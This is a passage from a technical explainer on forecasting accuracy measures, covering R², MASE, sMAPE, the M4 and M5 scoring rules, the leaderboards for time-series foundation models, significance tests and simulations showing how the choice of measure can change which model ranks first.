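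Two of Armstrong's objections do apply to the hold-out version. The first is that R² has no obvious connection with economic value. Campbell and Thompson found a connection for a particular kind of investor, but it required an economic model and the Sharpe ratio. The second is that people give too much weight to numbers that are easy to compare. Armstrong based this on a psychological study of other kinds of choices and knew of no study that had tested it with R².

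Li makes a sound case against using the squared correlation to measure accuracy. In a simulation where each prediction was a fixed multiple of the actual value, the correlation stayed at 1 for every multiple from 0.1 to 1.2. Li recommends VEcv, the "variance explained" by predictions for data the model has not seen. It is the hold-out R² written as a percentage. In the same simulation, VEcv was 96% when the predictions were 0.9 times the actual values, 33% at 0.6 times and −106% at 0.3 times.

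VEcv depends on how the variance of the data compares with the errors, so Li goes too far in calling it independent of that variance and a universal tool for comparing models from any discipline. Multiplying the forecasts and the actual values by the same number leaves VEcv unchanged. But the rising and alternating series above have errors of the same size, and their VEcv values are 99.88% and −300%.

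Li also recommends a version with absolute errors, which is one minus the relative absolute error. In Li's main simulations, the two measures ranked the predictions in the same order. Their rankings differ on Product A, where the absolute version gives Model 1 a score of 0 and Model 2 0.33.

Chicco and colleagues use the hold-out formula, so Armstrong's point about bias doesn't apply to them. They mainly argue that an MSE or MAE of 0.7 could be good or bad, whereas an R² of 0.8 clearly indicates a very good model whatever the distribution of the data. This is wrong for time series. A naive forecast of a rising series can score 0.9988, and the calendar-day average of a mountain river's flow can score over 0.8, while a forecast with an R² of 0.0043 can be valuable to an investor. They also say that R² is high only if a model predicts most values correctly, but the naive forecast of the rising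 series is wrong every day.

Their comparison with sMAPE is more convincing. They started with perfect predictions of the values 1 to 100, then changed the predictions for about ten neighbouring values to zero. Each zero prediction has the maximum sMAPE of 200%, so the average hardly depended on which values they chose. R² was 0.995 when the errors fell on the smallest values and −0.10 when they fell on the largest.

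Chicco and colleagues also compared three methods for predicting a liver diagnosis from the medical records of 615 people. R², MSE and RMSE ranked a random forest first, a linear regression second and a decision tree third, while MAPE and sMAPE put the decision tree first. The researchers argue that R² is the most informative measure partly because three of the six measures gave the same ranking as R². But those three are R² itself, MSE and RMSE, which always rank methods the same way on the same data, so their agreement is not independent support for R².

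The sMAPE results in that test seem to reflect the same problem as days without sales. The random forest scored 1.81 out of a maximum of 2, although its R² was 0.76. This would happen if the data recorded the 88% of people who were healthy as zero, since even a prediction slightly above zero would then get the maximum penalty. If so, the test shows that sMAPE is unsuitable for data with many zeros, but it provides little evidence about R².

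The medical tests also used a setting that suits R². The researchers put a random 80% of the patients in the training data, so the training and test groups had similar means and spread. The test mean was therefore close to the training mean, which someone could have used as a prediction. In a sales series with a trend or strong seasonality, the two means may differ, and the mean may be a baseline that any reasonable method beats.

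Baygin and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports R² also state its reference forecast and give the MAE and RMSE. For a time series, the reference could be the past mean, the naive forecast or the seasonal naive forecast.

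## Combining scores over many series

Every measure so far scores the forecasts for one series. A retailer with thousands of series usually wants one number for all of them, so it has to choose how to combine the scores.

### Pooling and averaging

Model 2 missed Product A's sales by 40 units in total, a WAPE of 8% on sales of 500. The shop's forecast for Product B missed by 6 units on sales of 10, a WAPE of 60%. The shop can combine the two in either of these ways:

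- **Pooling** adds up the errors and the sales of both products before dividing, which gives 46 / 510, or 9%.
- **Averaging** takes the mean of 8% and 60%, which is 34%.

Both figures are correct. The pooled figure is the total error as a share of all the units the shop sold, which is useful to a warehouse manager planning lorry space. The average is the error to expect for a product picked at random, which is useful to a planner responsible for every product or a researcher looking for a method that works on new series.

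Pooling is the same as weighting each product's WAPE by its sales, so Product A gets 98% of the weight. A perfect forecast for Product B would lower the pooled figure only from 9% to 8%, but it would lower the average from 34% to 4%. Pooling also fails Chatfield's test that changing the units of one series should not matter. If the shop counted Product B in single pieces instead of packs of 24, the pooled WAPE would rise to 25%, while the average would stay at 34%.

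Results from current models can also depend on this choice. *t0* (2026), which presents a time-series foundation model, checks how often the actual value falls below the model's median forecast, which should be half the time. Pooled over all forecasts in a set of 97 tasks, the share is exactly half. Averaged over the tasks, it is slightly lower, because the forecasts tend to be too low on tasks with few forecast steps, which have little effect on the pooled figure.

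### Averaging ratios

Dividing a model's error on each series by a baseline's error removes the units, but the forecaster then has to average ratios. If the model has half the baseline's MAE on one series and twice the baseline's MAE on another, the arithmetic mean of the ratios 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the model looks 25% worse than the baseline. Dividing the baseline's MAE by the model's instead gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so the baseline looks 25% worse than the model.

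The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It multiplies the m ratios and takes the m-th root, which here gives √(0.5 × 2) = 1, a tie. As with the GMRAE, the choice of baseline does not affect the order of the models.

Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, use scores of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, to argue that the average MASE overrates the baseline. This is true if an average of 1 is read as a tie with the baseline, but it is not a problem when comparing two models, because both use the same divisors. However, the divisors determine how much each series counts. Suppose one model misses by 5 units on one product and 20 on another, and a rival misses by 10 on both. If the naive forecast's average training error is 10 for each product, the model's average MASE is 1.25 and the rival's is 1.00. If the training error is 40 for the second product, the model's average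 falls to 0.50 and the rival's to 0.63, so the model wins. The geometric mean gives a tie in both cases.

The geometric mean also ignores how many units a change involves, a drawback that Armstrong and Collopy saw in relative errors. Suppose the baseline misses by 10 units on a small product and 100 on a large one. A model that halves the small error and doubles the large one raises the total error from 110 to 205 units, while a model that does the reverse lowers it to 70. Both models have a geometric mean relative error of 1. That may be acceptable to a researcher comparing methods, but it should not be to a shop that loses money on every unit of error.

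### The average relative MAE

Davydenko and Fildes built the geometric mean into a measure they first published in 2013, the average relative MAE (AvgRelMAE). The forecaster calculates the relative MAE, r, for each series. The next step is to average the logarithms of these ratios, weighting each by the number of forecasts for that series, n, and then undo the logarithm:

AvgRelMAE = exp[ (n₁ ln r₁ + … + n_m ln r_m) / (n₁ + … + n_m) ]

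A score of 0.90 means that the model's MAE is 10% lower than the baseline's on a typical series.

They tested it on 6,882 monthly sales forecasts from a maker of consumer goods, the same data in which they had found extreme scaled errors. Software produced each forecast, and the company's experts then adjusted many by hand. The table compares the forecasts before and after those adjustments, with the software's forecast as the baseline for the AvgRelMAE.

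| Measure | Forecasts that experts raised | Forecasts that experts lowered | All changed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 39% → 62% | 70% → 45% | 48% → 57% |
| Average WAPE | 37% → 42% | 33% → 24% | 36% → 37% |
| Average WAPE, trimmed | 34% → 35% | 29% → 21% | 33% → 31% |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 | 1.00 → 0.90 |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy on every measure. Across all changes, the experts made the average WAPE slightly worse, but this result depended on a few extreme cases and reverses when 5% of the data is left out as extreme values. Davydenko and Fildes conclude that the experts improved accuracy by 10% on average. This is a fair reading for a typical product, but it doesn't show that the company's total error fell by 10%, or at all.

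The measure works badly when errors are at or near zero. As with the GMRAE, a single perfect result makes the whole score 0, and if the baseline is perfect on one series, the score is infinite. Very small errors distort the score less severely. A model that ties with the baseline on 99 series and has a thousandth of the baseline's error on the hundredth scores 0.93, so it looks 7% better because of a single series. Zero or near-zero errors can easily occur with slow-moving products, where both forecasts may be zero and correct for a whole test.

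Davydenko and Fildes suggest dropping the highest and lowest 5% of the weighted logarithms, and found that any trim between 2% and 10% works reasonably well. They object to trimming percentage errors or the MASE because these have skewed distributions, and trimming both ends then biases the average. Logarithms of ratios are usually closer to symmetric. They also warn that with one forecast per series the AvgRelMAE equals the GMRAE, which can rank a method higher merely because its errors have a different distribution. In their experience, this effect is usually negligible with more than five forecasts per series.

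### The M4 score

The M4 competition ranked forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA), which combines two measures. *m4 summary*, a scoring script, shows the order of the steps. The script first averages a method's sMAPE and MASE over the series, then divides each average by that of a baseline called Naive2, and finally takes the mean of the two ratios:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

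Suppose Naive2 has an sMAPE of 14% and a MASE of 2.0, and another method has an sMAPE of 12.6% and a MASE of 1.6. The method's ratios to Naive2 are 0.90 and 0.80, and its overall weighted average (OWA) is the mean of the two, 0.85.

Naive2 is a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) describes how it works. The software uses a statistical test to check whether a series is seasonal. If so, it estimates how far each month or quarter usually lies above or below the trend, divides this pattern out, repeats the last adjusted value, and multiplies the pattern back in.

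The OWA gives equal credit for reducing sMAPE or MASE by 1% of Naive2's score on that measure. Naive2's scores therefore determine the relative weights of sMAPE and MASE, so a different baseline can change which method ranks first.

| | sMAPE | MASE | OWA if the baseline scores 14% and 2.0 | OWA if the baseline scores 14% and 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | 12% | 1.80 | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Model 4 | 13% | 1.65 | 0.877 | 0.759 |

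Model 4 scores best with the first baseline and Model 3 with the second, although the forecasts are the same in both cases. Multiplying each model's two ratios instead of adding them would have given the same winner with either baseline.

No single forecast is optimal for both halves of the score, either. The median is optimal for the MASE, while the optimal forecast for the sMAPE may be higher or lower than the median. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) avoid combining measures within a task because doing so makes it unclear what the forecaster should aim for.

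A combined score depends on the mix of series as well as on the formula. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of M4's 100,000 series, so they dominate the overall score, as Castle and colleagues note. Only 414 series, or 0.4%, are hourly, so a method could do badly on all of them with little effect on its rank.

Long series that grow by a steady percentage also get extra weight in the average MASE. Castle and colleagues derived that the naive forecast's MASE on such series rises roughly in proportion to their length. For example, if sales grow by 10% a year, the naive forecast's next error is 2.7 times the average past change after 25 years and 4.9 times after 50, because the average includes the small changes of the early years. Dividing the overall average by Naive2's average MASE does not remove the extra weight, since the division happens after the averaging.

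The organisers left out intermittent series and, as *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* explains, added a constant to series with low or negative values so that their smallest value became 10. Adding the constant keeps the sMAPE finite but also changes it. For example, a forecast of 2 for an actual value of 1 has an sMAPE of 67%, but adding 9 to both reduces it to 10%.

### The M5 score

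The M5 competition used retail sales, where zeros are common and products differ greatly in importance. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe the data as daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in three US states. Entrants also had to forecast totals, such as all sales of one department in one store, which brought the number of series to 42,840. The organisers wanted a measure that rewards forecasts of the mean, so they used the RMSSE for each series. The final score is a weighted sum:

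WRMSSE = w₁ × RMSSE₁ + … + w_m × RMSSE_m

The series form twelve equally weighted levels, from the total for all stores down to one product in one store. Within a level, each series is weighted by its share of sales in dollars over the last 28 days of the training period. If a level had only two products, with recent sales of $1,000 and $500 and RMSSEs of 0.71 and 0.90, its score would be (2/3 × 0.71) + (1/3 × 0.90) = 0.77.

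Dollar weights pass Chatfield's test, because a product brings in the same money whether the shop counts pieces or packs. They are also fixed before the hold-out period begins, so a forecaster can't influence them. But revenue is only a proxy for the cost of an error. A cheap product may deserve more weight than its revenue gives it if customers go elsewhere when it runs out.

Giving each level equal weight has a larger effect. The 30,490 series at the bottom level, one for each product in each store, together carry as much weight as the single series for total sales. The nine levels above the individual products have only 154 series but 75% of the weight. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a method gets overall sales right.

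Including totals in the score gives small shared errors more weight relative to large separate ones. If forecasts for 100 products have independent errors of about 10 units each, the errors partly cancel and typically total about 100 units. An error of just 1 unit in the same direction on every product also adds up to 100. A retailer planning deliveries and staff would want to penalise the shared error. A store manager worried about empty shelves would care more about the separate errors, which have little effect on the totals.

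Squared error suits this structure because forecasters can add up means across products, which they can't do with medians.

### Leaderboards for foundation models

The two main public leaderboards for time-series foundation models, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, both scale errors by those of a seasonal naive forecast and combine them with a geometric mean. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) originally divided each model's MAPE and its score for probability forecasts by those of the seasonal naive forecast, but ordered models by their average rank on the probability score instead of taking a geometric mean. On data about nature, one statistical method had an average MAPE 5.15 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, although its probability score was only 3% worse. A few values near zero could produce such a gap.

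The file history of the *GIFT-Eval* leaderboard records a later switch to the MASE and the geometric mean. In August 2025, Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL* page announced a ranking by MASE next to the existing one by probability score, so that visitors can choose between them. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), which applies the same rule to a related benchmark, gives the steps:

1. For each combination of dataset, frequency and horizon length, take the arithmetic mean of a model's MASE over the series.
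2. Divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's mean on the same series.
3. Take the geometric mean of these ratios over all combinations.

GIFT-Eval has 97 such combinations and makes the opposite choice to M4, weighting each equally regardless of size. Its 24,000 quarterly series form one combination, while its 22 series with a value every ten seconds form six, because they are split between two datasets, each tested at three horizon lengths. Those 22 series together therefore have six times the weight of the 24,000.

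fev-bench has 100 tasks from 96 datasets, and Shchur and colleagues avoided reusing a dataset at several horizons because the results would be closely related. Their skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios. To contain the problem of errors near zero, they Winsorize the ratios at 0.01 and 100.

These limits are wide enough for one task to change the ranking. If a model's ratio on one task fell from 0.53 to 0.01, its geometric mean over 100 tasks would fall by about 4%. In the results that *t0* reports for September 2026, TimesFM-3.0 leads with a skill score of 48.7% and Chronos-2 is second with 47.3%. Such a fall on one task would raise Chronos-2 to about 49.3% and put it first.

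When a model fails on a task, fev-bench gives it the seasonal naive forecast's score. When a model's developers report that it trained on a task's data, fev-bench substitutes the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. With this substitution, the model in *t0* has a skill score of 42.2%, compared with 42.9% using its own forecasts.

Newer benchmarks also use this approach. *WhatIf-Bench* adopted fev-bench's two summary scores, and *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) reports a geometric mean of MASE ratios together with the average rank.

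### Ranks and win rates

Ranks don't reflect the size of the errors, so extreme values can't dominate them. *TW3Cast* (2026) downloaded the GIFT-Eval results on 14 September 2026, found 129 entries with complete results, ranked them on each of the 97 combinations, and averaged each entry's ranks. fev-bench instead compares each model with the others on all tasks and reports its win rate, the share of comparisons in which it has the lower error, counting a tie as half a win.

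Shchur and colleagues show that the two rules order the models identically. If M models compete on a task without ties, the model with rank k beats M − k of its M − 1 opponents, so:

win rate = (M − average rank) / (M − 1)

With 129 entries, an average rank of 13.8 is a win rate of 90%.

A small invented table shows a weakness of both. The figures are each model's error divided by the seasonal naive forecast's.

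| Task | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average rank, P and Q only | 1.4 | 1.6 | |
| Average rank, all three | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Skill score | 22% | 31% | 21% |

When only P and Q are compared, P has the better average rank because it wins three of the five tasks. Adding R puts Q ahead, although the errors of P and Q have not changed. R is worse than Q on every task but beats P on tasks 4 and 5, which moves P down to third place on those tasks. The skill scores of P and Q do not depend on whether R is included, and they favour Q because P's three wins are narrow and its two losses are large.

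The same effect appears on the real leaderboard. Chronos-2 had a win rate of 91.4% when Shchur and colleagues published their results, but 81.2% in *t0*, which includes newer models. Its skill score is 47.3% in both. A win rate should therefore be reported with its date and the list of competing models. It is still useful, because a skill score alone can't show whether a model is slightly better almost everywhere or much better on a few tasks. In *t0*, the model TabPFN-TS-3 has a slightly higher skill score than TiRex (43.1% against 42.6%) but a much lower win rate (61.7% against 69.8%).

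### Whether a difference is more than chance

One of two models will almost always score better, even if they are equally good. For two forecasts of one series, the usual check is the Diebold-Mariano test. The analyst calculates the difference between the two models' scores in each period, d, and its average over the test. Dividing that average by its estimated standard deviation gives the test statistic:

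DM = average of d / standard deviation of that average

If the models are equally accurate and the test period is long, the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

On Product A, the absolute errors of Model 1 minus those of Model 2 are −2, 18, 18, 8 and −22. Their average is 4 and their standard deviation is 16.7. The standard error of the average is therefore 16.7 / √5 = 7.5, and DM is 4 / 7.5 = 0.53. With squared errors, DM is −0.03. Five days are too few for the normal distribution to apply, but both values are so small that there is no reason to believe either model is better. For forecasts several steps ahead, neighbouring errors tend to be related, and the estimate of the standard deviation has to allow for that.

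Franses recommends the MASE because it suits the Diebold-Mariano (DM) test. On a single series, the MASE divides every error by the same number Q. This divides both the numerator and the denominator of the DM statistic by Q, so the result is the same as for the MAE. The argument therefore supports the MAE equally well on a single series, and the MASE's only advantage is that its scores are also comparable between series.

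Franses's simulations, in which percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast gave badly distributed test statistics, were a hard case for percentage errors. The outcome was the sum of two random influences plus noise, and each of two models included only one of the influences, so neither model was better. In both versions of the simulation the outcome averaged zero, so the actual values were often close to zero and percentage errors were often enormous. The test would probably also work with percentage errors for a supermarket chain's weekly sales, which never come near zero.

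With many series, the analyst can test the scores of the series. Davydenko and Fildes apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the logarithms in their AvgRelMAE. The test ranks the logarithms by absolute value and checks whether the positive and negative ones have similar rank totals. The experts' changes to the forecasts made a significant difference overall (p < 0.01), but the evidence was weaker where they had raised the forecast (p < 0.05). The test treats the products as independent, but products from one company share seasons and promotions, so these p-values probably overstate the evidence.

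fev-bench uses a bootstrap. The software draws 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the benchmark, so that some appear twice and others not at all, recalculates the comparison between two models, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For models P and Q in the invented table, the same procedure on five tasks gives P a win rate against Q of 60%, with an interval from 20% to 100%. Even with 100 tasks, a model has to win about 60 of them before the interval excludes an even contest.

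On fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues found that Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of the other models they tested, but that TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to separate. They prefer intervals to the Nemenyi test, a common test on average ranks, because that test shows only whether a difference is significant, not how large it is.

Small gaps between models on GIFT-Eval are also uncertain. The first model in *t0* ranks below TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overall by probability score, but it beats TiRex on 51% of the 97 tasks and TimesFM-2.5 on 49%, with both uncertainty intervals running from about 40% to 60%. Of the five higher-ranked models compared with it, only Toto-2.0 is clearly better. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because many of the tasks reuse the same data at different horizons.

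*Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* compares a simple neural network with established methods on 1,200 quarterly series from the M4 competition. The network ranked second by average MASE and third by OWA, but pairwise tests generally could not distinguish it from the best statistical methods.

Even a very large number of series does not settle a ranking. Castle and colleagues scored one-step forecasts of yearly data at twelve successive dates, and the order of the methods sometimes changed from one date to another. The scores varied about as much for the 23,000 yearly series in the M4 competition as for the 645 in M3. If errors were independent across series, the larger set should have given much steadier results. Adding more series does not make up for having few forecast origins, because the conditions at one date can favour the same method on thousands of series.

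## Whether the choice of measure changes which model wins

Changing the measure can change how models rank, even when their forecasts stay the same. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In simulations, some measures can rank a forecaster who knows the true process behind one who knows nothing about it, but in several large comparisons on real data, most measures ranked the models in nearly the same order.

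### A simulated asset price

Gneiting built the best-known simulation of this kind. A computer generates the daily value of an asset, Y, by squaring a random number Z. Z has a normal distribution with mean zero, and its variance σ² changes from day to day:

Y = Z²

today's σ² = 0.20 × yesterday's Z² + 0.75 × yesterday's σ² + 0.05

A large movement raises the variance for the following days, as in real markets. The asset's value averages 1 in the long run, but it is well below that on most days and far above it on a few.

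Three forecasters predict the value one day ahead, 100,000 times. The statistician knows the formula and the day's σ², and forecasts the true mean, which is σ². The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who has the same information as the statistician but picks the optimal forecast for each measure.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | MAPE | Mean of absolute error ÷ forecast |
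|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 25.8 million % | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 139.6 million % | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 1.4 million % | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 100% | 0.75 |

In the first three columns, the statistician wins only on squared error. The asset's value is below σ² whenever Z is within one standard deviation of zero, so the true mean is too high a forecast on 68% of days. The pessimist is close on those days and far too low on the others, which gives it a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician. The optimist wins the last column because its errors are divided by its forecast of 5. For a fixed forecast, that score is the MAE divided by the forecast, which here is 4.35 / 5 = 0.87.

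Mr. Bayes has or shares the best score in every column. For absolute error he forecasts the median, 0.455σ², and for the last column he forecasts 2.366σ². The MAPE has no best forecast here, because a smaller forecast always has a lower expected score, so he forecasts 0.0000000001. The statistician's knowledge was therefore useful under every measure, but forecasting the mean took advantage of it only under squared error.

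The figures in the MAPE column could be very different in another run, because values near zero are so common in this simulation that the expected percentage error of the statistician's forecast is infinite. Few real series are this extreme, so the simulation shows that reversals can happen but not how often they do.

### Comparisons on real series

Koutsandreas and colleagues, in *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022), ran a large empirical comparison to test whether the ranking of methods changes much with the measure, and whether training on one measure and testing on another makes forecasts worse. They reported that discrepancies between measures were small, especially between those of the same type, such as two percentage measures.

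They compared methods by average rank, so some of the agreement may follow from arithmetic. On a single series, the MAE, WAPE, relative MAE and MASE always put models in the same order, so averaging the ranks across series gives identical results for all four measures.

Fildes and Makridakis had taken a similar view in *Forecasting and loss functions*. They considered matching the training loss to the measure impractical, because people use the same forecast for many purposes. They also saw little evidence that matching would change how methods compare, and concluded that a mismatch did not affect the results of forecasting competitions.

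In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy tested how much accuracy measures disagree when ranking forecasting methods. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition and divided each set into five groups with a similar mix of demographic, macroeconomic, industry and company data. For the annual series, they ranked 11 methods by six measures, once on a group of 18 series and once on all 90. The table gives the correlations between the rankings from pairs of measures for forecasts one year ahead.

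| Pair of measures | 18 series | 90 series |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE and median RAE | −0.31 | 0.79 |
| RMSE and geometric mean RAE | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| RMSE and MAPE | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| MAPE and geometric mean RAE | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| MAPE and Percent Better | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.34 | 0.68 |

With 18 series, some pairs of measures gave almost unrelated rankings, and the rankings by RMSE and median RAE had a weak negative correlation. With 90 series, most pairs agreed fairly well. Armstrong and Collopy reasoned that more data would not bring the measures closer together if they captured different things, so chance explained much of the disagreement with 18 series. The winner could still easily change at an average correlation of 0.68, which among 11 methods corresponds to a typical shift of two or three places.

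Some measures need far more data than others to give a stable ranking. To match the reliability of Percent Better with 18 annual series, a forecaster would need 18 series with the geometric mean RAE, 19 with the median RAE, 49 with the MAPE, 55 with the median absolute percentage error and 170 with the RMSE. Although Percent Better was the most reliable of the six measures, it agreed poorly with the consensus of all six (0.69, against about 0.9 for the MAPE), probably because it ignores the size of the errors.

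Armstrong and Collopy rated no measure good on every criterion. They recommended the geometric mean relative absolute error (RAE) for tuning a model, the median RAE for choosing between methods when there are few series, and the median absolute percentage error when there are many. All their series were economic or demographic, with a true zero, and all their methods extrapolated past values. They did not claim that the results apply to other kinds of data.

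Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested 25 methods on much spikier data, the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace for technical repair work. Their RMSSE and MASE rankings have a correlation of 0.90, and the same four models take the top four places on both, although DeepAR leads on the RMSSE and TimesFM 2.5 on the MASE.

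Some models lower in the rankings move more. Chronos-Bolt, a neural model, rises from fifteenth on the RMSSE to ninth on the MASE, while TSB, a method designed for intermittent demand, falls from ninth to fourteenth. These are the directions to expect if Chronos-Bolt's forecasts are close to medians, since TSB estimates average demand.

In the same data, what was being forecast mattered much more than which measure was used. The company's own method repeats the figure from the same month last year, adjusted for recent growth. Among 19 methods tested on the same dates, it ranked second for the marketplace's total and seventeenth for individual customers. Measuring the total by RMSSE instead of WAPE moved it only from second to first. Summing over customers cancels out their individual fluctuations and leaves a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast. On the public M5 data,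 a method of the same form came first for total sales and last for individual series.

### Intermittent demand

Disagreement between measures is much worse when most values are zero. Ebrahim and colleagues included such series in their simulated comparison of TimesFM-3 with classical methods. Each period has a 30% chance of a sale, and the size of a sale is 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number with a mean of 4, so mean demand is 1.5 units per period and median demand is zero. They generated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 periods, and forecast the next 12 periods of each.

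The table gives the range of scores across the four lengths. The last column is the mean error divided by the scale used in the MASE, and a positive number means the forecasts were too low.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Scaled mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every period | 0.668 to 0.718 | 0.785 to 0.825 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| TimesFM-3, its usual forecast | 0.683 to 0.780 | 0.774 to 0.806 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
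| TimesFM-3, mean of its nine deciles | 0.915 to 1.002 | 0.694 to 0.760 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Mean of the series' own history | 0.924 to 0.975 | 0.692 to 0.744 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| AutoARIMA, an automatic statistical model | 0.924 to 0.996 | 0.698 to 0.765 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

On the MASE, TimesFM-3 had errors 22% to 27% lower than those of the best general-purpose classical method, and it beat six methods designed for intermittent demand at every length. On the RMSSE, it lost to the best classical method at every length, by 5% to 13%. TimesFM-3 usually forecasts its estimate of the median, which here is at or near zero, and forecasting the median minimizes the expected MASE.

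A forecast of zero in every period scored even better on the MASE at every length, but a shop that followed it would never order anything. TimesFM-3's forecasts were not much more useful, because they fell short of demand by roughly four fifths or more.

Ebrahim and colleagues also calculated the "periods in stock", which treats forecasts as deliveries to a warehouse and adds up the stock balance over all periods, with backlogs counted as negative. If demand is constant and nothing arrives, the backlog grows by one period's demand each time, so the total after 12 periods is −(1 + 2 + … + 12) = −78 periods of demand. In the simulation, the total was −81 to −91 for the zero forecast, −74 to −81 for TimesFM-3 and −3 to −13 for the mean of the history.

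The third row of the table is the most informative. For each period, the researchers averaged the nine deciles that TimesFM-3 produces, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, into a forecast close to the mean. With this change, the same model went from trailing the best classical methods on the RMSSE to matching them, but it lost its lead on the MASE. Four other foundation models had results much like those of TimesFM-3's usual forecast.

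The sMAPE produced a third ranking. Of the six main methods, a naive forecast, which repeats the last value, scored best, at 84% to 87%, and TimesFM-3 scored worst, at 192% to 199%. TimesFM-3 probably scored badly because its forecasts were close to zero but not exactly zero, and any nonzero forecast gets the maximum sMAPE of 200% when there are no sales.

The winner also depended on how the researchers summarised the MASE. TimesFM-3 had a much lower average MASE than the naive forecast, but it was slightly less accurate on 65% to 72% of the series. That share is close to the 70% chance that a series' last value is zero, in which case the naive forecast is zero throughout. When the last value is a sale, the naive forecast repeats it in every period and is badly wrong.

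These results come from one simulated process whose periods are independent of each other, the easiest case for a simple average of past values. When Ebrahim and colleagues varied the frequency and size of the sales, the methods designed for intermittent demand kept their lead on the RMSSE at all four lengths.

### A claim about percentage errors

Ebrahim and colleagues also report that the best model depended on the measure for series with a slowly changing yearly pattern. The seasonal naive forecast had the lowest MAPE, with TimesFM-3 second, while AutoARIMA had the lowest MASE at every length from 48 periods upwards. They attribute the difference to MAPE treating high and low forecasts unequally.

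The two rankings cover different data. The MAPE figures average all four lengths, including the 24-period series, on which AutoARIMA did badly because two years of data were too few for it to detect the seasonal pattern. The MASE ranking leaves those series out. Averaging the MASE over the same four lengths gives a fair comparison:

| Method | Average MAPE | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.03 |
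| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.23 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.86% | 1.27 |
| Combination of three classical methods | 4.54% | 2.00 |
| AutoETS (automatic exponential smoothing) | 4.99% | 2.20 |
| Theta | 7.47% | 3.29 |

The order is identical, so the apparent reversal came from the short series. On five of the other seven types of series without zeros, the MAPE and the MASE also rank all six methods in the same order. On a type with a seasonal pattern and a slight trend, the third and fourth places swap. The winner changes only on a trending type, where the three leading methods are within about 1% of each other on the MASE.

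Most of these series stay near 100 and the forecasts usually miss by a few percent, so a percentage error is almost the same as an error in units. Real data gave a similar result. Ebrahim and colleagues scored 26 methods on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, and the same four competition entries took the top four places by both sMAPE and MASE.

### When every model gets the same score

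A measure can also fail to separate models. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested whether Chronos models forecast rainfall better at gauges that were in their training data. They used four versions of the model, with between 20 million and 709 million parameters, and 1,654 stretches of daily rainfall from the United States, each with 512 days of history and 64 days to forecast.

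About 73% of the days were dry, so every version's median forecast was zero on most days. When Yang and colleagues compared the smallest version with each larger one, the MASE was identical on 97.3% to 99.2% of the stretches. The version with 46 million parameters had an average MASE of 0.6398, the same as a forecast of no rain.

Those scores depended almost entirely on how much rain fell, so they don't show that the models were equally good or that a model 35 times larger brought no benefit. Rain was harder to forecast at the gauges from the training data than at similar gauges outside it, so the 5.2% higher MASE at the training gauges is not evidence that the models did worse on data they had already seen.

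Yang and colleagues instead used the model's own training loss, which did change with the model. They advise checking that a measure changes between models before quoting it. A quick way to check is to score an all-zero forecast alongside the real ones.

### How large the effect can be

These results fit together once the effect has a size. Suppose one forecaster knows the true distribution of a product's sales and forecasts the mean, and another forecasts whatever is optimal for the measure. For lognormal sales, in which doubling is about as likely as halving, the expected absolute errors have simple formulas. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x:

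error of the mean forecast = 2 × mean × [2Φ(σ/2) − 1]

error of the median forecast = mean × [2Φ(σ) − 1]

A similar calculation gives the MAPE. The table shows how much worse the mean forecast scores than the best possible forecast.

| σ | Handicap under the MAE | Handicap under the MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 189% |

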